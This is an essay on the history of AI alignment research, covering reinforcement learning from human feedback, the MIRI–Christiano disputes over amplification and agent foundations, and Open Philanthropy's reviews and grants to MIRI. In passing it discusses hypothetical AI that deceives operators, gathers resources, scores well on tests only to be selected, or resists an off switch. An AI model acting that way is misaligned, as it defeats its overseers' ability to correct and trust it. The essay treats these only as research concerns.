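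A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to give each moment a score that accounts for these choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores of clips A and B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

> e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

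A lead of 1 means a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. Because people occasionally choose wrongly even in clear cases, the predictor also assumes that 10% of their answers are random. The program then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize predicted reward, while people keep comparing new clips, mostly pairs on which several versions of the predictor disagree.

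People judged less than 1% of the system's experience. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of them, but it never beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. It did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in the driving game Enduro, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

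The system also learned behaviors that nobody had a reward function for. After 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright. This matters for Christiano's argument because it turned the vague aim "do what people would approve of" into working code.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also showed how a learned goal can fail. In one test on Pong, the researchers replaced the human judges with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. When the program made all its comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training. With human judges, this works only if they can recognise bad behaviour, an ability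 that amplification was meant to extend.

The method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, became far more important commercially than its early use in teaching backflips suggested. In *What just happened?*, a history of the field, Richard Ngo (2026), who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, traces the method through a series of papers on language models to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, and then to ChatGPT. Ngo believes the method helped make ChatGPT usable and so helped set off a rush of investment in AI.

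Christiano has since argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He also argued that holding the method back would have let people underestimate AI for longer, with more abrupt progress later. Ngo distrusts both arguments. He points out that OpenAI's raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a model without this training that had more than a hundred times as many parameters. But OpenAI had trained the small model on its raters' preferences, which weakens the comparison, and Ngo agreed that correcting for this might shrink the advantage a lot.

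### MIRI's case against "messy" AI

In January 2017 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, described the disagreement between Christiano and her colleagues as a set of opposing intuitions. Both sides thought that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and deceive its operators. They disagreed about whether designers could align "messy" AI, the kind found by gradient descent or brute-force search, or would need a "principled" AI derived from a theory of intelligence.

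Taylor's example of a principled design is minimax, a procedure for games such as chess that evaluates each move by working through the opponent's best reply, the best answer to that, and so on. People play in a rougher version of this way, so a designer can explain a move as one that an idealised player would make for the same reason. MIRI's researchers wanted this kind of explanation for everything a powerful AI did.

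Finding a program by search doesn't explain why it works. Suppose engineers search for a short program that does well on a large collection of games and tests, then give it quite different work in the real world. They have selected it only for its scores, and programs with very different aims can earn the same scores. A program that understood its situation might do well on the tests in order to be chosen.

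Testing an AI helps least on tasks whose results nobody can check. Taylor put the boundary at tasks that someone could score with less than about two weeks of work. People can reason beyond that boundary, as astronomers do about galaxies they will never visit, because simple rules of reasoning carry over from cases they can check. A brute-force search might also find programs that use such rules, and those programs would be very capable. A competitive aligned AI would need the same ability, but scoring well on checkable tasks would not prove that it used the ability for the right ends. This seems to be the best argument on MIRI's side. Christiano mostly accepted it and even favoured theoretical work on the problem, though not along the lines of MIRI's existing agenda.

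Christiano still preferred to start with messy AI. The success of deep learning suggested to him that good reasoning might be as untidy as biology, so the best systems would learn it rather than have it designed in. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field and were unlikely to invent better methods than everyone else, so they needed a way to make the systems other people built safe.

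#### A small extra cost, or a clear failure

In the discussion under Taylor's account, Christiano defined success as a recipe that takes the models, training algorithms and hardware of an AI research programme and produces an aligned AI that is about as capable. The extra cost should be "sublinear", growing more slowly than the cost of the programme. If alignment adds 10 to a project that costs 100, and 100 to one that costs 10,000, its share falls from 10% to 1%. With a linear cost, the share would stay at 10%. Christiano guessed that a sublinear cost was achievable but called both possibilities plausible.

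Where there was no way to align an AI, Christiano wanted a clear demonstration of that. He was already worried about one case, a program that models how people judge translations and then searches for the translation they would rate highest. He thought this might be an insurmountable obstacle to his most ambitious goal.

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, was more pessimistic than either side. Dai expected aligned AI to be less efficient than unaligned AI for many messy reasons, since human values are complex and everything built around them has to be designed, maintained and protected from attack. Dai thought efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible designs, and so doubted that anyone would find a fundamental reason why people couldn't build one. If someone proved that one design couldn't be both efficient and aligned, developers would just assume that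 another could. There might also be a recipe for aligning each of two technologies but none for aligning a system that combined them.

Christiano replied that he would deal with combinations as they became likely, and that a proof about one research programme would be enough to make people treat that programme with care. Taylor thought that if Dai was right, less than ten years of attempts would give good reason to believe the aligned versions would always be weaker, which would be almost as useful as a proof.

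Dai also thought MIRI too optimistic in hoping to build an aligned AI that could *beat* its unaligned rivals. Another doubt about both programmes was that people might need a lot of help to work out what they really value, and philosophy has no experiments to check the answers. Christiano's overseers might have to do this under time pressure, while hostile AIs sent them manipulative messages. Christiano thought an aligned AI could let people put off these questions and protect their ability to think them through later. The AI would then need to understand less, but it would still have to tell whether someone was thinking freely or being manipulated.

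### Yudkowsky's challenge to amplification

Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, was MIRI's most detailed attack on the proposal. Yudkowsky's general complaint was that too many of the plan's details were unsettled. Christiano could answer each objection, but the answer seemed to make some other difficulty worse, and Yudkowsky saw no version of the plan in which everything worked at once.

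One difficulty is explaining how many modest minds could combine into a powerful one. A thousand clerks could run a computer program by hand, each following a few simple rules, without any of them understanding what it does. If the program were a dangerous AI, the clerks' good intentions would not make it safe. Yudkowsky could not see how Hugh's assistants would reach superhuman understanding except in a similar way.

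Christiano answered that he was not claiming that safe parts always make a safe system. "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens", he wrote. It comes from particular pressures that push a system towards the wrong result. He wanted to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. This is a reasonable statement of what the method has to achieve, but it doesn't explain how to tell whether a given combination has added such a pressure.

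The other difficulty is making the first assistant safe. Yudkowsky granted that an *exact* imitation of a decent person would be as safe as that person, but he did not think the same of a reinforcement learner trained to win the person's approval. Defenders of amplification stressed that each new system is only slightly more capable than the aligned team overseeing it. Buck Shlegeris, who also took part in the discussion, guessed Yudkowsky would reply that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful for building one with an IQ of 200, but that nobody would get that far. Even the first round needs a learner so powerful that an optimiser with its own aims might form inside it. The disagreement is then about whether a learner can be strong enough to be useful before it is strong enough to be dangerous, and in 2018 neither side had much evidence.

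Christiano sought out objections to his approach. *Prize for probable problems* (2018) lists awards for them, including $5,000 to Dai for points about learning corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) in small pieces. An assistant that sees only a fragment of a task has little information for judging whether it is helping or undermining the person it works for.

By 2020 the debate had spread well beyond Christiano. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) compared amplification with ten other plans that all assumed existing machine learning. For each, he asked whether its training rewards the right goal, whether the trained system would pursue that goal, and whether the plan could compete on training cost and performance. Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI, so by then its staff included someone working on prosaic AI.

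### Ten years later

Ngo considers Christiano's forecast vindicated, because AGI is much closer than it was in 2016 and researchers have learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence since. He is much more critical of the research strategy. He thinks Christiano treated a theory of intelligence as useful mainly to people who wanted to build an aligned AGI from scratch, and overlooked using such a theory to align a neural network built without one. Ngo now works on agent foundations for that purpose. He suspects that Christiano thought of building an AGI and aligning it as separate steps, although developers can apply alignment methods throughout training.

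Ngo's criticism is fair to the 2016 post, which presents a deeper understanding of intelligence as MIRI's alternative to prosaic alignment, but less fair to Christiano's views as a whole. Two months after the post, Taylor reported that Christiano favoured theoretical work on how reasoning carries over to tasks nobody can check. She also imagined theorists finding an ideal but impractical algorithm, which his methods might then turn into a usable system with deep learning. That is close to the option Ngo said was missing, though Christiano and his colleagues did not make it the centre of their research.

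The ten years that Taylor allowed are almost over, and the programme has produced neither of the results Christiano wanted. Researchers had justified human feedback as a first step towards better ways of overseeing AI, but Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, they never took the next step. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled work on such oversight, and neither went far. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that amplification hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the assistants.

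Sam Marks, who leads research on overseeing advanced AI at Anthropic, replied to Ngo that it made sense to try the simple method first, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a more complicated one added anything. He also thought the results could have been much worse, because today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can read. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of this to luck. After another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised OpenAI's follow-up work on summarising text, Ngo moved somewhat towards thinking that human feedback had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

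Ngo also argues that Christiano's reputation for careful thought lent credibility to OpenAI's whole strategy, and that Christiano never criticised it in public while he worked there. Christiano told Ngo that, inside the company, he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models. The dispute revived in September 2026, when Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In a comment on his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026), one critic wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave with too little integrity. Another commenter questioned whether Christiano still had much influence on the field.

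## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI and MIRI's replies

While MIRI's researchers were looking for flaws in Christiano's programme, he was helping the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, to evaluate MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy was a joint initiative of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its 2016 verdict on MIRI was harsh. Christiano's own doubts, which he had set out separately, were milder.

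### Christiano's doubts about self-trust

Christiano's essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* is undated, but one of the 2016 reviewers cited it. In the essay, he asks whether anyone needs to work out in advance how an AI can trust its successors, the question that had led MIRI to Löb's theorem. He was "not yet convinced" that this was an especially important problem for AI safety.

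Suppose an AI, A, shares our values, can estimate any quantity as well as we can, and is considering whether to build a successor, B. A can estimate how good the world would be with B in it, and its estimate will not be predictably too high or too low. A can therefore make this decision like any other, without a special principle of self-trust. Christiano concluded that researchers would probably solve the problem of self-trust on the way to human-level AI, and that they could safely leave it to such an AI if they didn't.

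One objection is that an AI that rewrites itself many times must be almost certain about each change. At a risk of 0.1% per change, a thousand changes carry a total risk of 63%. Christiano thought far fewer changes mattered. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as productive, by which point the original work is obsolete. At the same risk per change, ten changes carry a total risk of about 1%. The dangerous kind of bug is also unusual, because it must change the program's aims while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended. Earlier versions could watch for such bugs as their successors ran.

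Christiano was also not worried by the logical paradoxes. He thought people trust their own judgment because it has served them well, much as they trust a wise colleague, and drop an opinion when they learn something new. If he found that he gave a 49% probability to the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability", he would change his mind and start believing it.

The argument is weakest in its assumption about A. An AI might estimate most things well and still misjudge successors much more capable than itself, and the essay doesn't show that ordinary good judgment covers that case. But Christiano did not reject the whole field. He agreed that nobody understood reasoning under "logical uncertainty" (uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too long to work out), and he thought self-reference might be a good test case for it. In 2015 he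 was still writing with MIRI's researchers, on "Reflective Oracles", a paper about game theory for AIs.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent four papers and an unpublished result called logical induction. All five belonged to "highly reliable agent design", the attempt within agent foundations to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. None came from the parts of the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* on designs that tolerate errors and on specifying values.

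At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection of papers favoured newer staff, to help show whether further hires were likely to be useful. It also avoided older papers that Christiano might have co-written, since he was one of the review's four technical advisors. The others were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI.

Two advisors reviewed each of the four papers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, heard and reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. At the end, the advisors spent a day discussing their impressions with Dewey; Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation; and Holden Karnofsky, the executive director.

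The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summarized the advisors' discussion by saying that an intelligent graduate student might produce a similar amount in one to three years without supervision, and substantially more with it. The advisors generally didn't think that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial for reducing the risk from AI, though some thought it could help. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

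Christiano had argued for preparing for just that case, so the consensus fits his views. But Open Philanthropy also reported that he had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisors and "tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work". It suggested that he might better understand how the work could help. The "we" in the write-up refers mainly to Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky. The published reviews are anonymous, and three of the four advisors allowed Open Philanthropy to publish theirs, so readers cannot tell which reviews, if any, are Christiano's. His review of logical induction is not among them, because Open Philanthropy published reviews only of the three finished papers.

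Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It thought one could make a case for any annual amount from zero to $1.5 million. Its reasons for giving something included uncertainty about its own assessment, MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem, and the chance that the research would improve. Part of the money was also thanks for the time MIRI's staff had put into the review. One of its reservations was its belief that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had sometimes made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

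### What MIRI had predicted

MIRI (2016) welcomed the grant as its largest so far and described the reviews as "generally negative". Its executive director, Nate Soares, thought the criticisms were reasonable, meaning that he either agreed with them or thought the disagreement needed a longer conversation. He had sent Open Philanthropy his forecasts before the reviews began, and later published them with his replies to the reviews in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016).

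| Paper | Soares's forecast for outside reviews (good / middling / bad) | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 10% / 65% / 25% | Technically impressive |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Not an important result |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 8% / 57% / 35% | Not an important result |

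Soares was right about the last two papers but too pessimistic about the first, which put a limited form of self-trust into software for checking proofs. He also expected no serious technical flaws. One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof of "Asymptotic Convergence" but suspected that the proof could be fixed. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI's Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

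Soares forecast a 70% chance that Christiano would consider "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" together to be legitimate progress on logical uncertainty. He expected the other advisors to feel that they didn't really understand why MIRI cared so much about the topic.

MIRI had also warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made progress. If so, the poor reviews are only weak evidence against the research. But the warning isn't evidence for the research either. It leaves outsiders with little to go on except the confidence of MIRI's own staff, and Open Philanthropy had no better test of the research.

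### Removing confusion

Several reviewers doubted that practical AI systems would reason by proving theorems, and so doubted that obstacles in logic would matter for those systems. Soares agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and wrote that building real systems out of theorem provers that reason about themselves was "in no way the goal". MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for expressing claims such as "this program outputs 7". A machine that reasons about long computations, including its own, has to judge such claims, and nobody had an adequate theory of how it should.

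MIRI aimed to remove this sort of confusion. Its researchers would imagine trying to design an aligned AI with a computer the size of Jupiter, then look for the steps they could not carry out even in principle. One reviewer suggested getting around the self-trust problem by starting an agent with enough trust for a very long but finite series of successors. Soares replied that MIRI had no such agents it wanted to run. It was studying the failure to learn what was missing from theories of reasoning, and using a large finite number would hide what was missing.

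The same reviewer also expected real agents to rely on rules of thumb. Soares answered that if these rules approximate an ideal that doesn't work, the approximation probably won't work well. This reply is less convincing because, as Soares noted elsewhere in the same document, people have managed to trust themselves reasonably well without any theory of self-trust.

Yudkowsky had explained before the reviews why he expected progress to look unimpressive. His example was an AI with an off switch. At first, people only joke that holding the switch might be dangerous. Progress begins when someone realises that nobody knows how to make an AI indifferent to whether people use the switch. Someone might then solve this for an ideal machine, and much later for a real one. Yudkowsky took difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". He expected techniques that work in a real AI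 to have a core simple enough to seem obvious to a reviewer.

Soares traced most of the disagreement to two beliefs. Compared with the advisors, he thought it would be much harder to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and easier for basic research to change which kind of AI came first. The first belief is still unresolved, but the second has held up poorly, because deep learning remained the leading approach and MIRI's theory did not change that.

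In May 2016 MIRI announced a second research agenda, about systems descended from existing machine learning. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas for this agenda, concentrating on how to choose the right objective for a system and how to prevent harm when the objective is slightly wrong. Open Philanthropy did not review the agenda thoroughly because there was so little work on it yet. It saw some promise in the agenda but doubted that MIRI had much of an advantage there, since Taylor was the only staff member with much practical experience of machine learning.

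By the time of MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Taylor had also written up the main motives for highly reliable agent design. She distinguished reasoning that an AI's designers understand from reasoning that develops inside the AI's parts. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, understood its search through possible moves but not what its neural network had learned about them. MIRI feared that in a much more powerful AI, the planning would happen in the parts nobody understood and would serve some arbitrary goal. It hoped that good planning has a simple core that theorists could discover and engineers could build AI around.

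Taylor conceded that the choice of particular topics, such as decision theory, rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly. Soares added in the discussion that he did not think anyone had to understand good planning to build a very capable AI. He would have been less worried if they had to, because they would then be forced to learn what they needed for safety.

### Dewey's critique

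Dewey explained his own doubts in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017). He accepted much of MIRI's case, including that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic and that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory. But he knew of no complete theory of this kind that had helped anyone prevent or fix a problem in a real AI system. The nearest examples were AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and the theory of prediction behind it. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired them, but this was a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for.

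Dewey gave about a 20% chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for alternatives, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He based his view of that alternative heavily on Christiano's writing but was careful not to claim to represent Christiano's views.

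He also doubted the research because few AI researchers championed it, and the advisors' opinions were probably his biggest single piece of evidence on this point. But he acknowledged that a lack of supporters can reflect poor communication. After talking to a few philosophers who had studied MIRI's decision theory seriously, he was fairly sure that it was a significant advance, yet it had not won over many philosophers either. Even at 10%, he was keen to fund some of the work, because other funders were likely to neglect it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size.

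Replying to Dewey, Soares compared the mistakes that worried him to a small decision in the design of the C programming language in the early 1970s. C marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. He did not expect AI code to need proof that it was safe, or even to be free of bugs. He also thought a project with a serious design flaw would most likely just fail to work. He cited Turing on computation, Shannon on information and Bayes on probability as examples of useful theory. These are good precedents for basic research in general but don't show that MIRI had chosen the right topics.

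Dewey was still puzzled about whether MIRI chose its problems to prevent particular failures. MIRI's side answered that it had many failures in mind, such as systems that mislead their programmers, but expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with most of them at once. Another commenter compared MIRI's work to a special logic that engineers use for software in which several processes change the same data. Such software is easy to get wrong, and the logic lets engineers state exactly what they want, for instance that every process waiting for a file will eventually get it. The logic is not part of the finished program and ignores most of what the program does, but it makes one kind of mistake much easier to avoid.

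#### Christiano compares the two agendas

In the same discussion, one participant worried that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find problems with it. Christiano accepted the basic point but argued that his proposals were already concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticise. He also expected many of their problems to appear in MIRI's approach.

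For example, a neural network may do well in training and then fail disastrously in a new situation, and so could a logical inductor. Both agendas also need to break thinking into small steps. MIRI needed steps that a computer could carry out, such as a single logical deduction, and had to specify them all in advance, whereas amplification needs steps that a person can carry out. Christiano therefore thought that a solution to agent foundations would also solve amplification, but not the reverse. His critic doubted this, because a method that starts from a precisely defined goal is no use to a person who cannot define one.

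Christiano concluded that researchers should concentrate on the difficulties common to both approaches rather than on decision theory, self-reference or logical uncertainty. In effect, he ranked most of MIRI's favourite problems below his own, but he did not call MIRI's work worthless.

One participant in the discussion also complained that all four advisors for the 2016 review had a machine learning background or favoured an approach based on it, and had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper on the risks of machine learning systems. Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted comparable sceptics before making a grant to OpenAI, where two of the four, Christiano and Amodei, now worked. Another participant agreed that the published account of the OpenAI grant looked bad, but could not think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano. The critic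 named several other possible advisors. The complaint has some force against the panel as a whole, but less against Christiano, who had worked on MIRI's problems himself and was the most favourable of the four.

### Logical induction and the larger grant

The confidential result in the 2016 review grew out of the two papers that had impressed the reviewers least. The method in "Inductive Coherence" respects logical relations. For example, if ten claims each give a different value for the billionth digit of π, their probabilities add up to no more than 1 once the claims are known to exclude one another. But the method could still strongly favour 7 for no good reason. The method in "Asymptotic Convergence" learns from patterns, and after enough digits it would assign 3 and 5 the same probability. Soares explained that the simple ways of achieving these two aims had turned out to be incompatible.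 Logical induction achieves both with Garrabrant and colleagues' market rule. If prices kept breaking a logical relation or failing to reflect a pattern, some trader could keep profiting from the error, which the rule forbids.

One advisor had objected that the long-run guarantee in "Inductive Coherence" gives little assurance of safety, because a reasoner could be certain of something false today as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. This objection still applies to logical induction. Soares replied that MIRI was using simple models to fill basic gaps in the theory of good reasoning, not aiming for perfection. When an outside reviewer complained that the method in "Inductive Coherence" would take exponential time, Soares answered that existing theories of ideal prediction were not computable at all, so even an impractically slow method was progress.

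In 2017 Open Philanthropy replaced its yearly $500,000 grant to MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, an average of $1.25 million a year, or about half of MIRI's annual budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. By then it had also made more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

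Most of its advisors' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One good review is weak support for more than doubling a grant if the research has to be likely to succeed, but better support if a small chance of enormous value is enough.

### Later views of the research and its funding

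In 2021 a reader asked Christiano about several mathematical approaches to AI safety, including the work of Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote "Optimal Predictors". He warned that his answer was half-baked. He liked well-posed problems and thought it was great to prove theorems about them, but he did not expect to apply the resulting algorithms directly to alignment. He hoped researchers would learn something useful while solving the problems. Soares had defended MIRI in a similar way five years earlier.

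In his 2026 history of the field, Richard Ngo argued that MIRI's early warnings about AI were strong evidence that it understood the problem deeply, and that any funder willing to take risks should have given it more money than it could use. By his figures, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and almost $10 million to groups at universities, so MIRI received less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety. Ngo blamed deference to prestige. He also described the 2016 grant as largely a payment for taking part in the review. This overstates the role of that payment, because Open Philanthropy had written that MIRI's participation alone would not justify the full amount.

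Wei Dai replied that Ngo was ignoring MIRI's own bad judgment. For years MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps only one philosopher, and Dai argued that more money in 2016 would have paid for the attempt. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still held this plan in 2016. He added that the plan would fail gracefully anyway, because its first step was solving agent foundations. Dai cited a plan from around 2013 that MIRI had not clearly withdrawn, and recalled Taylor saying some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI.

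The 2016 write-up gives some evidence of how MIRI would have spent the money. Soares told Open Philanthropy that a budget of $3–4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. Anything beyond that would fund prizes for solving open technical problems in AI safety. These plans do not rule out a later attempt to build an AI, but they make Dai's claim about the 2016 money hard to sustain. They give Ngo less support on whether the extra research would have mattered for the AI that people actually built. One early contributor to agent foundations, whose main result the program-equilibrium paper credits, said in the 2026 discussion that the field had little connection to current AI and was "only" an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy.
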